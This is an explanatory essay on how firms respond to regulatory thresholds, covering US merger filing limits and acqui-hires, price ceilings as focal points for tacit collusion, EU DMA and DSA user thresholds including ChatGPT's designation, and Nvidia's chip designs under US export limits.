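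In December 2025, the FTC sued to stop Henkel, which makes Loctite glue, from buying its competitor Liquid Nails for $725 million. A central dispute was how to define the market. The FTC counted only construction adhesive cartridges sold through retailers. National Law Review's *FTC’s New Litigation Strategy Sticks* notes that this left out distributors, which carry more brands and mostly serve professionals. Henkel argued that the FTC's definition was too narrow because it excluded sales through distributors, and too broad because it grouped products that did not compete closely.

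The court accepted the FTC's market and blocked the deal in August 2026. Mondaq's *Henkel/Liquid Nails* reports that the merged firm would have held 84 per cent of that market by sales value. For that share to fall to 30 per cent, the excluded sales would have had to be 1.8 times as large as retail sales, even assuming neither brand sold anything there. The court also had direct evidence of rivalry, including documents in which each company named the other as its main competitor, so the government would have had a strong case even without a presumption.

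### Who has to notify

The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires companies planning a large enough merger to notify both agencies and then wait, generally for 30 days, before completing it. The agencies can extend the wait by requesting more information. The dollar thresholds rise each year with gross national product, and National Law Review's *FTC Announces Revised HSR Act Thresholds and Increased Filing Fees* (2026) lists the current ones. Companies need not report a deal worth $133.9 million or less, but they must report one worth more than $535.5 million unless a specific exemption applies. Between those values, they generally have to file only if one party has assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million.

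Filing thresholds determine which mergers companies must report to the agencies in advance. A merger below them can still break the law, and the agencies can challenge it before or after completion. But the agencies may never hear of it, or may hear of it only after the companies have combined their factories and dismissed staff.

*Philadelphia National Bank* and the index both use market shares, while the filing limits use deal value. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), small deals are exempt because they are unlikely to raise serious competition concerns, so exempting them saves everyone time and money. Wollmann, in *How to Get Away with Merger*, objects that a small merger can do substantial harm in an industry made up of many separate markets, and that governments cannot block mergers they don't know about. He studied dialysis, where patients need a clinic close to home. A company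 that buys the only other clinic in a town may create a local monopoly for a few million dollars. Similarly, a bakery with $10 million of rye sales would probably sell for far less than $133.9 million, so the merger that raised the rye index by 3,200 would need no filing.

The limit creates a notch, which is a jump in costs for deals that cross it. The filing fee is a minor part of that jump, at $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals. The delay and the risk of a challenge can cost far more. If two companies value a deal at $135 million, they can avoid filing by cutting the price by $1.1 million, and the buyer may be able to compensate the seller in some other way.

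Companies respond to cutoff dates as well as threshold values. In February 2025, the FTC introduced a longer notification form. Ferguson reported that staff normally received filings for 35 to 50 transactions a week, but received filings for about 200 in the last week of the old form. Companies could avoid the extra paperwork by filing sooner, without changing the merger itself. A court struck down the new form a year later, and the FTC appealed.

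### Three studies of deals below the limit

A harmful merger may escape review because the firms structured it to fall below the filing threshold, or because it was small anyway. Even without manipulating a deal's size, firms may attempt mergers that they would have avoided if the agencies were monitoring them.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied a sudden change in the filing threshold. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, an amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the threshold from $15 million to $50 million and removed a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares acquired. Wollmann used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. He compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to notify, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. A general merger boom should have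 affected both sides of these comparisons.

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to firms responding to weaker scrutiny. A company buying a competitor for $30 million could benefit from the change without adjusting the price. The study therefore measures the loss of deterrence across the whole exempt range, and the effect would have been the same even if every company had reported its deal value honestly.

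Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that the study does not show that these mergers harmed competition. The objection is fair, because competitors may merge to save costs, and some of the deals that the old rule deterred could have been harmless.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examined deals close to the filing threshold. The study followed more than 16,000 drug projects, some of which changed owners, to see which ones companies continued to develop. Buyers were about 23 per cent less likely to continue a project if it overlapped with a drug they already had. An estimated 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of acquisitions in the sample were made to shut down a future competitor.

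Overlapping acquisitions clustered just below the notification limit, but acquisitions without an overlap did not. If drug companies just preferred certain prices, both groups should have clustered there. The difference suggests that buyers who had reason to fear a review kept their deals small enough to avoid one. It doesn't show whether they negotiated the price down or picked targets that already cost slightly less than the limit.

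The strongest evidence that companies adjust a deal's measured value comes from Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023). In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, they found about 40 per cent more deals just below the filing threshold than the overall distribution of deal values would predict. A lack of scrutiny for small deals would by itself raise numbers throughout the exempt range, but would not concentrate deals just below the threshold.

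These deals also tended to have contract terms that left more room to negotiate or assign a lower value. For example, a buyer may promise a further payment if sales reach a target, and someone has to estimate what that promise is worth today. A low estimate can bring the deal under the limit without making the merger smaller.

Kepler and his co-authors also found that share values, profit margins and product prices rose after these deals for both the buyers and their competitors. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient would normally hurt its competitors, so this pattern fits weaker competition better. The finding answers part of Stapp's objection, but only for deals near the threshold, and most of the mergers Wollmann studied were not near it.

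### When a device counts as avoidance

Under Rule 801.90, the agencies must ignore any device that companies adopt to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) recounts how they used the rule against Beazer, a British construction company that wanted to buy the American firm Koppers. In 1987, when the filing threshold was $15 million, Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares and formed a partnership with two financial institutions. No partner held half of the partnership, so under the filing rules it had no parent company, and it did not meet the size test itself. The partnership bought more Koppers shares without filing, and Beazer later acquired the institutions' portion under an agreement made in advance. The agencies sued in 1992, and Beazer paid $760,000.

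The partnership had little purpose except to avoid a filing. A company that pays $133 million for a business worth about that much is harder to accuse of using a device to avoid filing, even if both sides had the filing threshold in mind. HSF Kramer describes enforcement of the rule as sporadic, and the agencies have mostly brought clear cases. The rule therefore does little about the modest price adjustments that Kepler and his co-authors detected.

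### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Since 2024, large technology companies have found a way to take over much of an AI start-up without crossing any filing threshold, whatever they pay. The buyer hires the founders and leading engineers and takes a non-exclusive licence to the technology. The start-up remains a separate company and may still license the technology to others. Lawyers call this an acqui-hire, or sometimes a reverse acqui-hire.

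In December 2025, Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, agreed to pay $20 billion for such a licence from Groq, which makes specialized chips for running AI models. Groq's chief executive, president and core engineers joined Nvidia. The companies did not file, although the price was about 150 times the filing limit then being prepared for 2026. The FTC's notification office has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR rules, and hiring people does not require a filing either. Earlier in 2025, Google had reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a similar arrangement with Windsurf, a coding-tool start-up. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* lists comparable deals between Microsoft and Inflection, Amazon and Adept, and Google and Character.AI.

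Whether this is gaming depends on what the start-up can still do after the deal. HSF Kramer argues that Rule 801.90 should not apply unless a deal involves subterfuge and lacks economic substance. Nvidia did get a licence and employees, and Groq still runs a cloud service and may license its technology to anyone. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had already questioned that last point in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia, arguing that the licence would be worth less to other companies because the people who would have improved the technology had left. If they are right, competitors gain little from the licence being non-exclusive.

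The British competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of nearly all of Inflection's staff as a merger and cleared it, while the European Commission made no decision because its jurisdiction was limited. In 2025, the Commission was encouraging member states to refer to it similar deals that fell outside the usual notification rules.

In the United States, Ferguson said in January 2026 that acqui-hires had become "a big enough deal" for the FTC to examine closely. Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* reports that he ruled out a single rule for all such deals but left open the possibility of guidance. Fellow commissioner Mark Meador warned that companies might hire talent mainly to keep it from rivals. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* reports that in March Assefi, the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division,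 called the deals a "red flag".

That month the two agencies also asked for comments on changing the filing rules. FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes an "uptick" in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor, including combinations of licences and acqui-hires. The agencies suspected that companies had structured some of these deals to avoid filing. But Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), which reviews developments up to the autumn, found that American enforcers had not yet taken action against such a deal.

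The agencies would have to change what counts as an acquisition, since a $20 billion payment already exceeds the dollar limit and lowering the limit would not help. According to a National Law Review summary of his *Yale Law Journal* article, David Wong argues that a start-up's skilled staff are an asset under the Clayton Act, so hiring them can be an acquisition even if the start-up stays independent. That reading would let the agencies challenge such a deal in court, but for a filing rule, companies also need to know in advance which hires count. Counting every hire would require notification of ordinary recruitment, while a threshold of, say, half a start-up's engineers would let a buyer avoid filing by hiring slightly fewer.

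## Price ceilings as focal points for collusion

A legal maximum price can change what competing companies expect of each other, whereas a merger filing limit affects companies one deal at a time. Legislators cap prices to protect buyers, but a cap could raise prices if it becomes a focal point for rivals who would like to charge more together. This could happen even when the cap is well above the going price and sellers are free to charge less.

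Economists call the result tacit collusion. Firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to do the same. The hypothesis concerns non-binding ceilings, which are higher than the price a firm would charge without the law. Firms also charge the maximum under a binding ceiling, but only because the law stops them from charging more.

### Two banks and a ceiling of 18 per cent

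In a hypothetical example, two banks issue credit cards in one state. Lending costs each of them 12 per cent a year, including defaults and a normal return on capital. Customers borrow 10 × (32 − r) million dollars, where r is the interest rate in per cent. They all choose the bank with the lower rate, or split equally if the rates are the same. The rate falls to about 12 per cent if the banks compete hard, whereas a bank with no competitor would charge 22 per cent.

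| Rate both banks charge | Each bank's yearly profit | Profit in the year a bank undercuts by half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | $1.8m | $2.8m |
| 16% | $3.2m | $5.8m |
| 18% | $4.2m | $8.0m |
| 20% | $4.8m | $9.4m |
| 22% | $5.0m | $10.0m |

A bank that undercuts a rival charging 18 per cent gains $3.8 million in the first year. The rival then retaliates, the rate drops to 12 per cent, and neither bank earns more than a normal return, so the first bank loses $4.2 million in every later year.

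A bank that slightly undercuts its rival roughly doubles its profit for a year but earns nothing afterwards. If π is the bank's yearly profit from matching its rival and d is today's value of a dollar earned next year, matching is worth π/(1 − d) and undercutting is worth about 2π. So at every rate above 12 per cent and up to 22 per cent, matching is better if d is above one half.

Repeated contact explains how a high rate can last, but not which rate the banks will choose. In this example both banks would like 22 per cent, because their costs are identical. Real banks have different costs and don't know each other's, so each has to guess what the other will charge. If one charges 20 per cent while the other charges 16, the first loses every customer and the second makes $6.4 million. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, models firms that all know a price increase will be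 matched but don't know who should lead or at what price. In his model, prices settle below the level the best collusive arrangement would reach.

Now suppose the state caps the rate at 18 per cent. The cap rules out 20 and 22, and makes 18 the obvious choice among the rates that remain. Whether borrowers lose depends on what the banks would have charged without the cap. If the banks would have failed to coordinate and competed down to 12, borrowers pay 6 percentage points more. If the banks would have coordinated on 22, borrowers pay 4 percentage points less.

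### Credit card rates in the 1980s

Between 1975 and 1982, about half of American banks charged exactly 18 per cent on credit cards, their legal maximum. This fits the hypothesis that the ceiling served as a focal point for collusion, but it would also happen if the ceiling simply kept banks from charging more. Banks were paying very high interest on their own borrowing by the start of the 1980s, so many might have charged 19 or 20 per cent if the law had let them.

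Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, used data from the 1980s to try to determine whether credit card issuers charged the ceiling rate because the ceiling was binding or because they were colluding at a non-binding one. Most issuers in their sample faced a state ceiling, and the working-paper version reports that well over half charged exactly that rate. Their statistical model allows for both explanations.

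Suppose costs and local conditions imply that 30 of every 100 banks would charge more than 18 per cent if they could. The ceiling should then hold those 30 at exactly 18 per cent. If 60 banks charge exactly 18 per cent, the other 30 need a different explanation, such as tacit collusion. Nobody observes the rate a bank would have charged without the ceiling, so the split between the two groups depends on how well the model predicts that rate.

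Knittel and Stango concluded that tacit collusion at non-binding ceilings was prevalent in the early 1980s. Their finding concerns how often banks settled at the ceiling. The cost to borrowers also depends on the rate they would otherwise have paid, as the two-bank example shows.

The working paper also reports that collusion was more common where a few banks dominated the market and where costs were high, and less common where the ceiling was high. A binding ceiling would produce much the same pattern, because high costs and weak competition make banks want to charge more, and a high ceiling gives them room to do it. The results might therefore look similar if the model had misclassified some binding ceilings as collusion.

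The result for demand is more helpful. Collusion was less likely when demand was high, although strong demand would normally raise rates and make a ceiling bind more often. Theories of collusion predict this result. If demand in the two-bank example doubles for one year, the immediate gain from undercutting at 18 per cent rises from $3.8 million to about $7.6 million, while the later losses stay the same.

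Banks might have favoured 18 per cent even without a statute, because it works out at 1.5 per cent a month, a convenient figure for a monthly bill. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that American petrol prices are higher and change less often where more stations use odd-numbered prices, especially ones ending in 5 or 9. Those endings do not come from any law, so a pricing habit may explain some of the coordination that Knittel and Stango attribute to ceilings.

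By the end of the 1980s, collusion at the ceilings had become harder to sustain, which Knittel and Stango attribute to the growth of a national credit card market. The Supreme Court's 1978 *Marquette* decision had allowed banks to lend across state lines at the maximum rate of their home state. *Credit Cards and Retail Firms* (Hall, 2024) describes this as effectively ending interest-rate caps nationwide, although most issuers in Knittel and Stango's sample still had a state ceiling in the 1980s. Local banks all charging 18 per cent now faced lenders from states with a different ceiling or none, and those lenders had no particular reason to treat 18 per cent as the obvious rate.

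Evidence from Canada is similar but weaker. Giberson's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* describes a study that linked the introduction of petrol price ceilings to a price rise of 1 to 1.2 cents a litre. The researchers suggested that the ceilings had become focal points but could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms.

### Experiments that did not find the effect

Laboratory researchers know whether a ceiling binds because they set the costs and demand. *Price ceilings as focal points* (2009), a chapter in a volume edited by Hinloopen and Normann, compared experimental markets with and without a ceiling. Prices were lower in the markets with a ceiling, and the static Nash equilibrium predicted them accurately. In that equilibrium, a firm that considers only current profit has no reason to change its price if the others keep theirs.

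The early experiments may have made collusion too difficult for a focal point to have any effect. *Collusion through price ceilings* (2011) therefore used a design intended to give the effect the best possible chance of appearing. Even so, collusion was as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and the static equilibrium again predicted prices fairly well. The paper suggests that economists may need to reinterpret the field studies.

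Price controls can also affect a market without any focal point. Experiments in 1981 and 1983 showed that non-binding ceilings and floors changed prices in auctions, although standard theory predicts no effect. *Double Auction Dynamics* examines this with simulated traders who bid at random but never at a loss. These traders have no expectations about each other, but a ceiling still removes their highest offers, which would tend to lower the average price. A change in prices after a government introduces a ceiling is therefore weak evidence of coordination unless researchers can see how individual firms behaved.

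The experiments are a serious problem for the simple hypothesis that a published maximum is enough to make firms collude. They are less of a problem for the narrower hypothesis that a ceiling helps firms collude if they are already willing not to undercut each other. A focal point helps firms agree on a price, but it doesn't stop them undercutting it. If the students in the 2011 experiment were unwilling to give up the quick gain from undercutting, a ceiling could not have helped them collude. Established banks that already trusted each other not to start a price war might have needed only a price to agree on, which a ceiling could provide.

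The order in which firms set prices may also matter. *Price Leadership and Unequal Market Sharing* (Dijkstra, 2015) found that pairs of sellers in a laboratory colluded more when one set its price first than when both chose at once, provided that they split the market equally at equal prices. A bank can announce a rate and wait to see who follows, which is not possible in experiments where everyone chooses simultaneously.

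Firms outside the laboratory also have much more time to learn to trust each other. Banks in the same state may compete for decades, while a laboratory market can end before its participants have developed that trust.

### Petrol stations in Perth

*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) tracks this kind of learning day by day, using 1.6 million prices from 687 petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, from 2001 to the start of 2015. BP was the largest retailer, with about 22 per cent of stations. Caltex and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths together had another 46 per cent.

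Petrol prices in Perth move in cycles. Stations raise prices sharply, by 11 cents a litre on average, and then undercut each other a little every day until the next jump. Before 2009, the jumps came on various days of the week, and a cycle could last from 7 to 35 days. By 2012, the main retailers were raising prices every Thursday and usually cutting them by exactly 2 cents on each of the next six days, though no regulator had suggested either the day or the amount.

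In April 2009, BP began raising prices at all its stations on Wednesdays, and the other retailers followed on Thursdays. This was risky because BP charged more than its rivals until they followed. In August, Caltex switched to Fridays and the others did too, but BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, charging 10 to 15 per cent more than its rivals for two days each week. Then it gave up, and the cycle became unstable.

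In March 2010, BP skipped its usual Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on a Thursday. The following week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all moved to Thursdays, while some BP stations went back to leading on Wednesdays. About ten weeks later BP skipped Wednesday again, apparently to see whether the others would move without a leader. Caltex did, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. When BP repeated the test in 2011, all of them moved together. BP stopped leading altogether in August 2012, and the Thursday increases continued.

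The 2-cent cuts spread more quickly. In April 2010, between 55 and 68 per cent of the stations in each of the four big chains made cuts of exactly that size. Gull, an independent chain, adopted them gradually over the next three years. Byrne and de Roos suggest that Gull may have been slower to learn the pattern or may have had more to gain from undercutting.

Together, the two conventions made it easy to raise the price for the whole week. If the margin over the wholesale price is 17 cents on Thursday and falls by 2 cents a day, it is 5 cents by the next Wednesday and averages 11. Adding a cent to the first day's margin adds a cent to every other day's. BP gradually raised its jump-day margin from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012.

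Average margins in Perth more than doubled after March 2010, from 4.85 to 10.01 cents a litre. Part of this increase was a national trend. Relative to other Australian cities, Perth's margins rose by between 1 and 3.5 cents, depending on which years and weeks Byrne and de Roos included. They can't rule out that the companies also spoke to each other, but a single phone call would not easily explain three years of trials and partial failures.

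### When firms converge on a number

Perth had hundreds of petrol stations, but four companies ran two-thirds of them, so only a few firms had to coordinate. Knittel and Stango's results suggest that concentration helps collusion and that new competitors from outside make it harder. Firms also have to expect to compete with each other repeatedly, or the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent.

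Firms must also be able to see each other's choices. Since 2001, a state scheme called Fuelwatch had required every Perth station to submit the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep to it for 24 hours. The government published the prices online to help drivers find cheap petrol, which also let each retailer check what its competitors charged. But Fuelwatch had been running for eight years before the Thursday price increases began, so visibility alone was not enough.

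Until then, the retailers had lacked a pattern they could follow without negotiating it. They could have monitored a far more complicated scheme, since they had every station's price every day. Byrne and de Roos think BP chose simple rules because they are easy to try out and signal, and because any departure from them is obvious. Even so, establishing the Thursday increases took more than three years, and BP lost some business in the process. A legal maximum is just as simple, and every firm can use it from the day the law takes effect, though it will be of little use if it is so high that firms don't expect each other to charge it.

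The laboratory results suggest that a conspicuous number doesn't stop sellers from undercutting each other when the temptation is strong. Convergence should be easier where nobody gains much by departing from the common number, as when legislators reuse a training-compute threshold from another jurisdiction's law. Sellers do gain from undercutting, so they also need enough patience and confidence in each other to resist it. If they manage this without communicating, a competition authority may have no case against them, because the law, as Byrne and de Roos point out, targets direct communication between competitors rather than high prices themselves.

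## User and turnover thresholds for large platforms in EU law

Competition authorities usually have to prove that a company dominates a market before they can restrict its conduct. The European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service took more than six years. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) lets the Commission start from numerical thresholds instead. It imposes a fixed list of duties on "gatekeepers", the large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers online. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above competitors' in search results.

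The DMA describes a gatekeeper in general terms and attaches a numeric presumption to each part of the description.

| What makes a company a gatekeeper | When the Commission presumes it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
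| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position | The same user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The DMA's user thresholds apply to each service separately, and only to the types of service the Act lists, such as search engines, social networks, browsers and app stores. The same company can therefore be a gatekeeper for one service but not for another.

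### From notification to designation

A company that reaches the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can submit arguments against the presumption with its notification. If they are clearly strong enough, the Commission does not designate the company for that service, and if they are weak, it designates the company anyway. If the case is unclear, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. A designated company has six months to comply.

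The Commission can also investigate a service that misses the thresholds and designate it on other evidence. It did this in April 2024 with iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had fewer than 45 million end users but far more than 10,000 business users.

Under the DMA, the Commission should also disregard a company's arguments about how to define the market or about the efficiency of its conduct. This avoids the kind of dispute over market definition that decides many merger cases.

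### Why Gmail escaped and TikTok did not

In September 2023, the Commission named its first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It accepted at once that Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com were not gateways, although both met the thresholds. In February 2024, after market investigations, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service.

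A service can have many users without businesses depending on it to reach them. Email runs on open standards, so a shop can write to a Gmail user from any provider's account. Bing had been competing with Google since 2009 and still handled only a few per cent of European searches. iMessage mostly carries private conversations, and in much of Europe people prefer WhatsApp.

According to Macfarlanes, a London law firm, TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance was the only gatekeeper with EU turnover below €7.5 billion, and the Commission relied on its market value instead. ByteDance argued that this value came mainly from China and so was a poor measure of its impact in Europe. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed its challenge in July 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)*, 2024). The judges accepted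 the Commission's view that a high worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected the company's financial strength and its capacity to make money from those users.

ByteDance also called TikTok a challenger to established networks. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU* explains that the court agreed this was true in 2018. But TikTok had since strengthened its position, even after Meta and Alphabet launched rival short-video services. It had reached about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU, while Bing had not grown comparably.

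In Wolters Kluwer's summary, the company's remaining arguments were that it had no ecosystem of linked services to exploit and that many of its users were also on other networks. The second resembles the argument about email but is weaker, because a shop can reach a Gmail user without dealing with Google but has to use TikTok to appear in someone's TikTok feed, even if that person also has an Instagram account.

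### How strong a rebuttal has to be

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the judges to dismiss the appeal. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that the judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases and were expected to rule in the coming months.

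The main legal question is how much doubt a company must raise about the presumption. The DMA requires arguments that "manifestly call into question" it. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that ByteDance thought doubts should be enough to force a market investigation. The General Court had required "a high degree of plausibility". Biondi kept that standard and said the arguments must be compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses. If a company meets the standard, he would require the Commission to conduct a market investigation before rejecting its arguments. But the company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with the notification.

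The choice of standard largely determines what kind of thresholds these are. If any doubt led to an investigation, the thresholds would be little more than a filter, because every well-advised company would raise some doubt. The thresholds would be close to a bright line if a company needed near-certainty. Biondi's version is nearer to the bright line, and it also matters for the EU's AI Act, which uses wording similar to the DMA's for its training-compute presumption.

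Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, objects that it reverses ordinary competition law, in which the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can bring new evidence to court. He is right about the difference, but the legislature made the change to avoid long investigations of companies whose importance is fairly obvious. The change disadvantages a company that meets the thresholds but should not be covered, and that finds its best evidence too late.

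### Splitting a service

Article 13 of the DMA forbids a company from dividing one service into several to stay below the user thresholds, whether by contract, by technical means or in any other way, and lets the Commission designate the company regardless. A marketplace with 60 million users would gain nothing by reopening as two sites with 30 million each. The clause resembles the American rule against structuring a deal to avoid a merger filing.

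The Commission has not based any prominent designation on this clause. In the closest dispute, Apple argued in 2023 that Safari was three browsers, for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version reached the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one browser because they serve the same purpose. It did not have to show that Apple had divided Safari to escape the law. That would have been difficult, because separate versions for separate devices are normal in the industry.

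### Forty-five million users under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in the same year as the DMA, deals with illegal content and risks to the public. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create, pay for a yearly outside audit and give researchers access to data. Fines for breaches can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

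The DSA's threshold of 45 million users matches the DMA's, but the DSA has no turnover test and no three-year period. It also does not exempt a company that shows its service is harmless. Amazon argued in court that the law treated marketplaces like social networks, even though social networks carry risks that marketplaces do not. Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA* reports that the General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025, holding that the threshold was within the legislature's discretion and not arbitrary.

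A company that wants to avoid designation therefore has to argue that the law does not cover its type of service, or that it has fewer users than the Commission thinks. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, made both arguments. It sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers, and only hosting other sellers makes it an online platform under the DSA. About 83.3 million people used the site each month. Other sellers accounted for 37 per cent of sales, so Zalando counted only 37 per cent of these users, or 30.8 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025).

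The General Court rejected this method in September 2025. Under the DSA, a person counts as a user after seeing information from another seller, even without buying anything. Zalando could not tell who had seen such information. When Zalando and another seller offered the same item, customers saw a shared page and learned who the seller was only after choosing a size, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). The court therefore let the Commission count all 83 million people as users.

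A share of sales is a poor guide to exposure. Suppose that 37 per cent of the products on the site come from other sellers and that people browse at random. A visitor who looks at one product has a 37 per cent chance of seeing another seller's, while a visitor who looks at two has a 1 − 0.63², or about 60 per cent, chance of seeing at least one from another seller. If every visitor looked at just two products, about 50 million people would count, which is above the threshold.

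Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the law was applied unevenly because there was no common counting method. The Commission has the power to prescribe a method but had not done so by November 2026.

The method used to count users can greatly change the total, as in the case of Stripchat, an adult video site. Its owner, Technius, declared 31.8 million monthly users in 2023, based on estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Technius removed duplicate visitors, then cut the total by 49 per cent to exclude people who left after one page. The Commission replied that Similarweb's count of unique visitors already filtered out many of these people. It used the figure before the cut, about 62 million, and designated the site in December 2023.

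Similarweb later revised its method and put the number for the same period at 37.3 million. The General Court still upheld the designation in October 2026. ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026) reports that the judges looked only at the information available when the Commission decided. This approach makes designations more reliable, but it also means the Commission could lawfully designate a site that, on the best later estimate, was 17 per cent below the threshold. The remedy for such an error is slow. The Commission can lift a designation once a service has stayed below 45 million for a year, as it did for Stripchat in 2025.

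Because the rules leave so much room for argument, a company near the threshold could probably find a defensible way to count its users that puts it just below. Some companies still declare a figure above it. For example, the gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users in 2026, less than 4 per cent above the threshold, and the Commission designated it.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

For a long time, it was unclear which legal category ChatGPT belonged to, even though its user numbers were clear. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT does this when it retrieves pages from the web, but not when it answers only from what its model learned in training. OpenAI has published user numbers only for the search function.

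| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The early figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The March 2025 figure was just under the threshold and the next was nearly three times as high, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't holding the reported number down to stay below the threshold.

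OpenAI doesn't explain how it identifies a search user. ChatGPT often searches the web without being asked, so the count depends partly on how OpenAI designs the product. If OpenAI made searches more frequent, the count could rise without anyone new using ChatGPT. Unlike Zalando, OpenAI could separate the relevant users from the rest, and its count was still far above the threshold.

The Commission began assessing the figures in October 2025. A spokesman said language models could fall under the DSA but this needed case-by-case analysis, according to The News. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that category. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online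 Search Engine' under DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

It is less clear how far those duties extend to ordinary conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find no sign that the decision separates the two. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging, and add that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which may include the chat function. Suppose a teenager describes suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and it replies without searching the web. OpenAI must assess its search engine's effects on minors and mental health, but whether that duty covers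 this conversation depends on which reading the Commission adopts.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also think a gatekeeper designation under the DMA is now plausible, since the DMA covers search engines. The presumption would take longer to apply. The two laws count users differently, but if OpenAI's published figures are a rough guide, ChatGPT search passed 45 million users during 2025 and could not complete three financial years above that number before the end of 2027. The Commission could act earlier through a market investigation, as it did with iPadOS, but it would have to prove ChatGPT's importance without the presumption.

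## Performance limits in US chip export controls

Limits on chip performance are unusually easy to design around because a chip designer can set a processor's speed to within a per cent or two, whereas an online platform can't decide exactly how many people will visit it next month. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The US government fears that China would use the best ones for weapons design, military planning and surveillance, so since October 2022 it has required export licences for chips whose specifications exceed published limits. Nvidia has twice designed chips for China that stayed below the limits, and each time the government has responded by changing what it measures.

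### The 2022 limits and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processed, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be capable of exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions but excluding links to its own working memory. The agency would refuse most licence applications.

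Developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between chips are slow, they spend part of their time waiting. So it was reasonable to expect that a fast chip with slow links would be less useful for training.

Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s, so it only just met both conditions. Its successor, the H100, was well above both thresholds. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing just one specification. In late 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both new chips kept their full speed for AI calculations.

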